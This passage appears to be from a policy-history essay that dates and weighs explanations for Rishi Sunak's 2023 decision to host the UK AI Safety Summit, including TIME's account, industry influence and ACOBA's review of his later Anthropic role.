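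- It had no published agenda beyond the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". On 21 June officials were still asking outside experts where Britain should concentrate its safety research, as the minutes of the AI Council (2023) show. This was the council's last meeting, because the department wanted to consult individual advisers as it needed them, and the minutes do not mention the summit. On 10 August Akin's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) still listed as an open question who in government was in charge of the event.
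- It had not decided what the summit should produce. Camrose said countries would "agree" safety measures. In the announcement of Hogarth's appointment, they would "explore" an assessment of the risks and "work towards" shared standards. The website of Dr Luke Evans MP quotes a Foreign Office minister, Anne-Marie Trevelyan, as telling him that the summit would tackle the challenge of agreeing a global framework. The experts at the workshop had suggested six kinds of result, from a joint statement to new international institutions. On 4 July Sunak told a committee of senior MPs that the summit was "about just bringing people together", as reported by Hayward (2023), in *Sunak lowers expectations for global AI regulation*.

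## When the decision was taken and competing explanations of why

The date of Sunak's decision limits the possible reasons for it. If he already had a summit in mind on 24 May, the extinction-risk statement published on 30 May cannot have given him the idea. But the only detailed account of what he said on 24 May may be unreliable, because it includes two things he should not have been able to say then.

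### TIME's dating problem

TIME reports that when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, he asked why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, then invited them to the summit that Britain "was planning to host that November". But the Center for AI Safety published the declaration six days after the meeting, and the government named no month when it announced the summit in June. TIME's other dates are correct. It puts the launch of the Foundation Model Taskforce a month before the meeting and Sunak's London Tech Week speech about three weeks after it.

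The reference to November identifies the summit for people reading in 2025, who knew when it had taken place. Sunak may not have mentioned the month himself. He could have invited three company heads to a meeting later in the year without having a month in mind.

The declaration is harder to identify. It cannot have been the March letter calling for a pause, because Altman did not sign it. Sunak may have known about the extinction-risk statement before it came out, since it had been circulating inside the AI companies and all three men could have signed it by 24 May. Some other signatories, such as Marc Warner, also had contacts in Downing Street.

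No known document shows that anyone told Sunak. When he discussed the statement with broadcasters on 30 May, he mentioned meeting the company heads the week before but did not say they had discussed the statement there. If he had seen the text in confidence, he would have had good reason to leave that out.

Alternatively, TIME's two sources may have merged two conversations. Government officials negotiated with all three companies over access to their models before Sunak announced that access on 12 June, and somebody could easily have asked about the statement during those talks. Twenty months later, a person who remembered both discussions might well have recalled them as one meeting.

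The claim about the invitation is better supported than the one about the question on the declaration, and either could be true without the other. Fox News relayed a similar report in early June 2023, when nobody had any reason to make the story neater. But it said only that Sunak had discussed the idea of a summit with the three men, not that he had invited them, so perhaps he was finding out whether they would come.

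### The first reports and the likely dates

The earliest known report of a British summit appeared in the Daily Mail on 27 May, when Churchill wrote that Conservative MPs were pressing Sunak to host one every year. Another version of his article, *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI*, makes the same claim. Churchill's wording suggests that the question was still open, since MPs do not usually press a prime minister to do what he has already agreed to do. But No 10 could also have encouraged the story, because a plan looks better if the prime minister's own party is demanding it.

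The first known report that Sunak himself wanted to host a summit is a newspaper article summarised on the LessWrong forum under the heading *Rishi to outline his vision for Britain to take the world lead*. The article mentions Altman's meeting with Sunak, which dates it to between Monday 29 May and Sunday 4 June.

The Times had a different story on Saturday 3 June. NDTV's summary of it mentions the proposed watchdog but not a summit, and describes the plans as at an early stage. A government source spoke only of the need for "international alignment". Either Downing Street had not yet decided what to propose in Washington, or different people were briefing reporters about the ideas they liked best.

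By 4 June, therefore, Sunak wanted a summit, and he had probably raised the idea by 24 May. The narrowest plausible period for the decision is the twelve days from 24 May to 4 June. The start of this period is less certain than the end. Sunak did not mention a summit in the joint statement of 24 May or to broadcasters on 30 May, but governments often keep plans private until they are ready to announce them, so he could have decided earlier in May.

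Sunak's own recollection slightly supports this. In 2026 he recalled colleagues doubting that Britain could organise a summit in about six months. The summit opened on 1 November, so six months earlier was the beginning of May, while the announcement came less than five months before the summit. But six months is a round number that he gave three years later, so it can't reliably date the decision.

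On 8 November 2023, Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Sunak had decided to hold the summit "in the summer". Taken literally, that leaves only the first week of June. But Clifford mentioned the date in passing, while answering a question about the meaning of safety. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who gave evidence beside him, was also imprecise about timing, saying that Ian Hogarth had joined the taskforce about six months earlier when it was less than five. Clifford's answer is compatible with a decision in late May, and is more useful as evidence against one in March or April.

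The official register of Sunak's meetings does not settle the matter either. A dated note by his private office would be much better evidence than any of these recollections.

### Alarm about the risks

If fear of AI motivated Sunak, he would probably have changed course soon after hearing something frightening and been willing to give something up to act on it.

Sunak did change course. The taskforce moved from building models towards testing them, and he began to discuss existential threats in public. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) recalls that policymakers were "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit. He was still talking about the dangers in October, months after the headlines about extinction. In the speech covered by LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*, he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical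 or biological weapons and help terrorists spread fear on a greater scale.

It is harder to say which warning prompted the decision. The extinction-risk statement came days before the announcement, but probably after Sunak had raised the idea of a summit with the companies. Dragoş Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament who had himself called for a summit, told ITPro Today that Sunak only really began to sound the alarm after the pause letter in March, and that everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" before then.

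Tudorache's date seems too early. Nearly four weeks after the letter, Sunak launched a taskforce whose main purpose was to make Britain competitive. The private conversations of the following month, from Sunak's meeting with DeepMind on 24 April to the one with the three company heads, fit better. But the records do not show what effect these meetings had on anyone.

There is less evidence that Sunak was willing to make sacrifices for safety. He proposed no law, and he had already announced the money he described in June as safety funding. Tudorache said it made no sense to see a substantial risk "and then you do nothing about it". Sunak replied to this kind of criticism in his October speech by saying that Britain should not "rush to regulate". He announced an institute to test AI models instead.

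That order was defensible because nobody yet knew how to establish that an advanced model was safe, which made it hard to write a law requiring safety. But the government could have sought a legal power to inspect models without knowing what it would find. Instead, it relied on a voluntary promise. Sunak was probably worried about AI, but not enough to confront the companies that made it.

### A short time to act

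Clifford gave the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a more specific reason for the hurry. OpenAI finished building GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, he said, and then spent six months testing it, mostly with its own staff. It could wait because no significant competitor was offering a chatbot based on a large language model. By late 2023 it had rivals, and every month of testing kept the product from customers for longer. Clifford thought the commercial pressure to release the next model early would be very large.

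The companies also lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst threats to national security, so governments had to work out how to test models before the much larger ones expected in 2024 came out. Clifford called this period "the calm before the storm" and attributed the thought to Sunak. He said elsewhere that Sunak believed Britain was small and nimble enough to act in time.

A prime minister who reasoned like this would choose something quick and not expect too much from it. Sunak did pick the only one of the three ideas reported before his trip that he could deliver in 2023. Clifford told the committee that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

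People were also making this argument at the time, so Clifford did not invent it afterwards. Tony Blair and William Hague had argued in February that Britain had a limited period in which to use its lead, and on 5 June Clifford discussed on television what models might be capable of two years later. He may still have made the argument neater in retrospect, and he was describing the thoughts of a prime minister who had appointed him.

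Clifford's account of China seems to simplify what happened. He told ChinaTalk that the government's position "early on" was that an international conversation about AI governance would not be credible unless it at least invited China. In June, however, Downing Street was promising a summit of like-minded countries. Clifford may have meant early in his ten weeks of work on the summit, in which case his account would match his experience without describing the original plan.

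He told ChinaTalk that the timing was also lucky because, in the autumn of 2023, American restrictions on chip exports seemed to be working and China felt far behind, which made it readier to talk. Chinese confidence had since recovered, and he was unsure whether the same summit could have produced even a thin agreement a few months later. This is an argument for holding the summit when Britain did, but it cannot explain the decision in the spring, when the government had not yet decided to invite China.

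The need for speed also does not explain why Sunak wanted a summit, which required Joe Biden's support. He could act quickly without Biden by hiring testers and paying for more research, and he did both.

### A role for Britain after Brexit

When Sunak arrived in Washington, Bloomberg reported that critics thought Britain had lost influence over AI, as it had over trade, by leaving the European Union. An analyst told the American broadcaster NPR that Sunak was in "something of a scramble" to find an influential role in the debate, and that this would be very hard for him (Al-Kassab and Frayer, 2023).

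A government looking for a new role would want to chair a meeting on a subject that nobody else had taken. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, came close to confirming this in October when, according to ITPro Today, he said Sunak had chosen to focus on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7. The timing fits this explanation, because the G7 leaders had set up their own talks on generative AI only five days before Sunak met the company heads.

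However, White explained the choice of subject, not why Downing Street wanted to hold a summit. He also spoke months later, when the G7 had just published a code of conduct for AI companies and reporters wanted to know why Britain needed a separate event. A gap in the diplomatic calendar could have made existential risk a more attractive subject to Sunak without being the reason he cared about it.

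The watchdog fits the explanation that Britain was seeking influence even better than the summit does, because a permanent agency in London would have given Britain a place in every later discussion, which one meeting could not guarantee. A minister recommended London for it in early June, and Sunak still spoke of a "geographical home" for AI safety regulation on 12 June.

Sunak denied that Britain needed to recover influence, and Bloomberg reported that he cited his meeting with the company heads as proof that he was already leading. He could have believed this and still wanted more influence. A stronger objection to the Brexit explanation is that Britain had been outside the EU for more than three years by then. Brexit may explain why a leading role appealed to Sunak, but something else, such as ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it, must explain why he sought one in AI that spring.

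### Attracting AI companies

In June, Sánchez-Graells (2023) raised the suspicion, in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, that Sunak mainly wanted to help British companies. By October, this suspicion was widespread. ITPro Today reported that many researchers and civil society leaders believed he was courting influential technology companies while the pound was falling and the economy was close to recession.

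Money was certainly at stake, although estimates of how much varied widely. TIME later valued the British AI economy at £5.8 billion in 2023, well above the government's figure that June. ITPro Today cited an American trade agency's estimate of more than $21 billion and its forecast that AI could add $1 trillion to the British economy by 2035. OpenAI and Anthropic opened London offices within about a year of the summit.

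Sunak's actions fit this explanation. He kept regulation light, discussed Google's investments with Sundar Pichai two days after meeting the other company heads, and filled much of the summit announcement with praise for British AI. Reggie Babin, a lawyer at a lobbying firm and former chief counsel to the US Senate majority leader, told ITPro Today that the British were "very much invested in growing the sector", which he thought might make them reluctant to restrict companies.

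But a prime minister who wanted only investment had no need to talk about extinction. Comparing AI's risks to those of pandemics and nuclear war was an odd way to promote the industry, and Jeremy Hunt had promoted it in April without talking about extinction.

People who favour the economic explanation can reply that safety was part of the sales pitch. Sunak told executives at London Tech Week that his government understood their industry and that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". A danger some years away also requires fewer rules now than biased hiring software does. This reply is plausible for companies such as Anthropic, which had built its reputation on safety, but less so for the many smaller British companies, which wanted data, capital and customers and had little to gain from discussing superintelligence.

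### Votes and legacy

Sunak's Conservatives were far behind in the polls in 2023, and he had to face an election by January 2025. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder* said Sunak "needed this AI summit to project success at home". ITPro Today reported that people in Britain saw his interest in AI regulation as an attempt to improve his image.

An AI summit was a poor way to win votes. It would not obviously help with any of Sunak's five priorities before the election. It also gave him no useful dispute with Labour, which supported stricter rules and did not oppose the meeting. Any prime minister would welcome a photograph with world leaders, but Sunak could get one at the G7.

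The explanation that Sunak wanted to be remembered fits rather better. He ended his London Tech Week speech by imagining researchers at the British Library in 200 years' time, and said he was determined they would find that his government had met the moment with "courage, vision, and determination". But he was flattering an audience whose help he wanted, and he had already announced the summit, so the passage shows how he liked to present the decision, not necessarily why he took it.

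Sunak stood by the summit when it began to look risky. A week before it opened, the Institute for Government (2023) noted that critics were attacking the narrow guest list and the focus on hypothetical dangers. Kamala Harris had only just confirmed her attendance, and Ursula von der Leyen had not confirmed hers. Sunak responded with a major speech. This looks like conviction, but by then he was so closely associated with the summit that backing away would have been difficult.

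Nearly every prime minister hopes to be remembered well, so ambition of this kind is almost impossible to rule out, but it explains very little about why Rishi Sunak chose AI.

### The influence charge

The most serious accusation is that the government adopted other people's priorities. In September 2023 Politico published an article by Laurie Clarke headlined "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, cites the article in arguing that worries about extinction often crowded out concern about the harms companies were already causing. The institute says that attention moved away from passing new rules and enforcing existing laws, and that the interest of philanthropists and governments in extreme risks brought governments closer to the companies.

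spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) puts the charge much more crudely. The online magazine claims that "weirdos have captured Westminster", meaning followers of several ideologies, including effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with the money and time they have, and many have concluded that preventing human extinction should come near the top. spiked argues that the movement owed its respectability to rich donors, among them the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud.

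Companies and effective altruists did not want all the same things, so it helps to consider them separately.

The official register of Sunak's meetings shows that the companies had access to him. The result also suited them, because it involved voluntary promises and no new law. In October, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak said that the companies had "trusted the UK with privileged access to their models" and that this made Britain well placed to create a safety institute. A government that depends on such trust has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies.

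But Sunak's government had decided against new AI laws in March, before the meetings with the three chief executives, so the companies did not have to talk it out of regulation. In May Altman asked the US Senate for licences and a regulator, which was more than Sunak was offering. The AI Now Institute answers that this kind of request committed Altman to little, since within fifteen months his company was lobbying against a minor safety measure. The lobbying is a fair reason to doubt Altman's sincerity, but it does not show that he or anyone else persuaded Sunak to hold a summit.

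The British government was also less compliant than the accusation of capture suggests. After Sunak announced the companies' promise of access, his officials asked for the models' weights. TIME reports that the companies refused to consider handing over their most valuable property, partly because other governments, including undemocratic ones, might then demand the same. The officials dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. They later obtained a promise that the companies would not keep logs of the government's tests. The government's retreat over the weights nevertheless shows that the companies had more bargaining power once the work began.

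There is strong evidence that effective altruism influenced ideas about AI risk, but little that it led to the decision to host a summit. People close to the movement had been writing about extinction from AI for years, and some advised the government. But no known document shows anyone from the movement proposing a summit to Sunak before June. Many who warned about AI that spring, including Hinton, had reached their views through their own work on the technology.

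After visiting Beijing to prepare for the summit, Clifford told ChinaTalk that people there sorted the risks of AI much as a post on an effective altruism forum would, down to systems that copy themselves without human help. He did not know how much of this was cause and effect. If Chinese researchers could take up these ideas without an adviser in Downing Street, so could British ministers, and Sunak's use of them does not prove that somebody planted them. But a movement that supplies the terms in which everyone discusses a problem still influences what governments notice, even without access to the prime minister.

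Officials disputed the claim that extreme risks had displaced all other concerns. Mian told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the supposed division between people worried about present harms and people worried about existential ones was "massively oversold". Clifford said bias counted as a safety risk and described a demonstration at the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the wording of a question suggested the person asking was working class.

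This is a decent defence of the November summit but gives little information about the plan in June. By November, critics had spent months complaining about the agenda and guest list, and ITPro Today reports that Harris's office helped get civil society leaders invited. In the same evidence session, Clifford acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk.

### Sunak's role at Anthropic

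In 2025 Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the three companies he had invited to Downing Street. Former ministers had to seek advice on such jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), a watchdog that considered whether a new post might look like a reward for decisions in office or give an employer unfair access to government.

In a letter to Sunak, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), ACOBA explained why it saw no sign that he had done anything as prime minister in the expectation of this job. He had met Anthropic only once, at the meeting of 24 May 2023, apart from possible encounters at large events. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic specifically, as opposed to the whole sector. Sunak said that the company had approached him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would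 donate his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had founded.

The watchdog still imposed conditions. For two years after leaving office, until July 2026, Sunak could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, start contact with it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government work. He had to limit his work to strategy, economics and geopolitics.

The timing makes a simple bargain unlikely. In May 2023 Anthropic was two years old, and Sunak had been prime minister for seven months. The company would have had to wait more than two years to return a favour that its two main competitors had also received.

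But ACOBA was judging a job application, not investigating the origins of the summit, and it relied largely on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told it. Its distinction between decisions about one company and decisions about a sector also does little to answer critics, who accuse Sunak of adopting an agenda that suited the leading companies as a group, not of favouring Anthropic over OpenAI. ACOBA accepted that some of his policies could be seen as benefiting a company like Anthropic, directly or indirectly.

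ACOBA called the 24 May meeting a "roundtable", but if TIME is right, Sunak obtained access to the companies' models there and invited them to the summit. The Cabinet Office told ACOBA that agreements between Anthropic and the government came after Sunak left office. That is hard to reconcile with the promise of access he announced in June 2023, or with Clifford's evidence to the committee in November 2023, when he said officials were negotiating formal access agreements with all three companies. Perhaps the Cabinet Office did not count a voluntary promise as an agreement.

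Sunak told ACOBA that his background in finance and technology, rather than his time in office, made him a natural fit for the post. It is hard to believe that his time as prime minister played no part, since his knowledge of geopolitics was part of what he was offering. A politician who hopes to work in technology also has a reason to stay on good terms with the whole industry, even if no company has promised him anything. No watchdog could test for such a hope, and Sunak was interested in technology well before he had any power over it.
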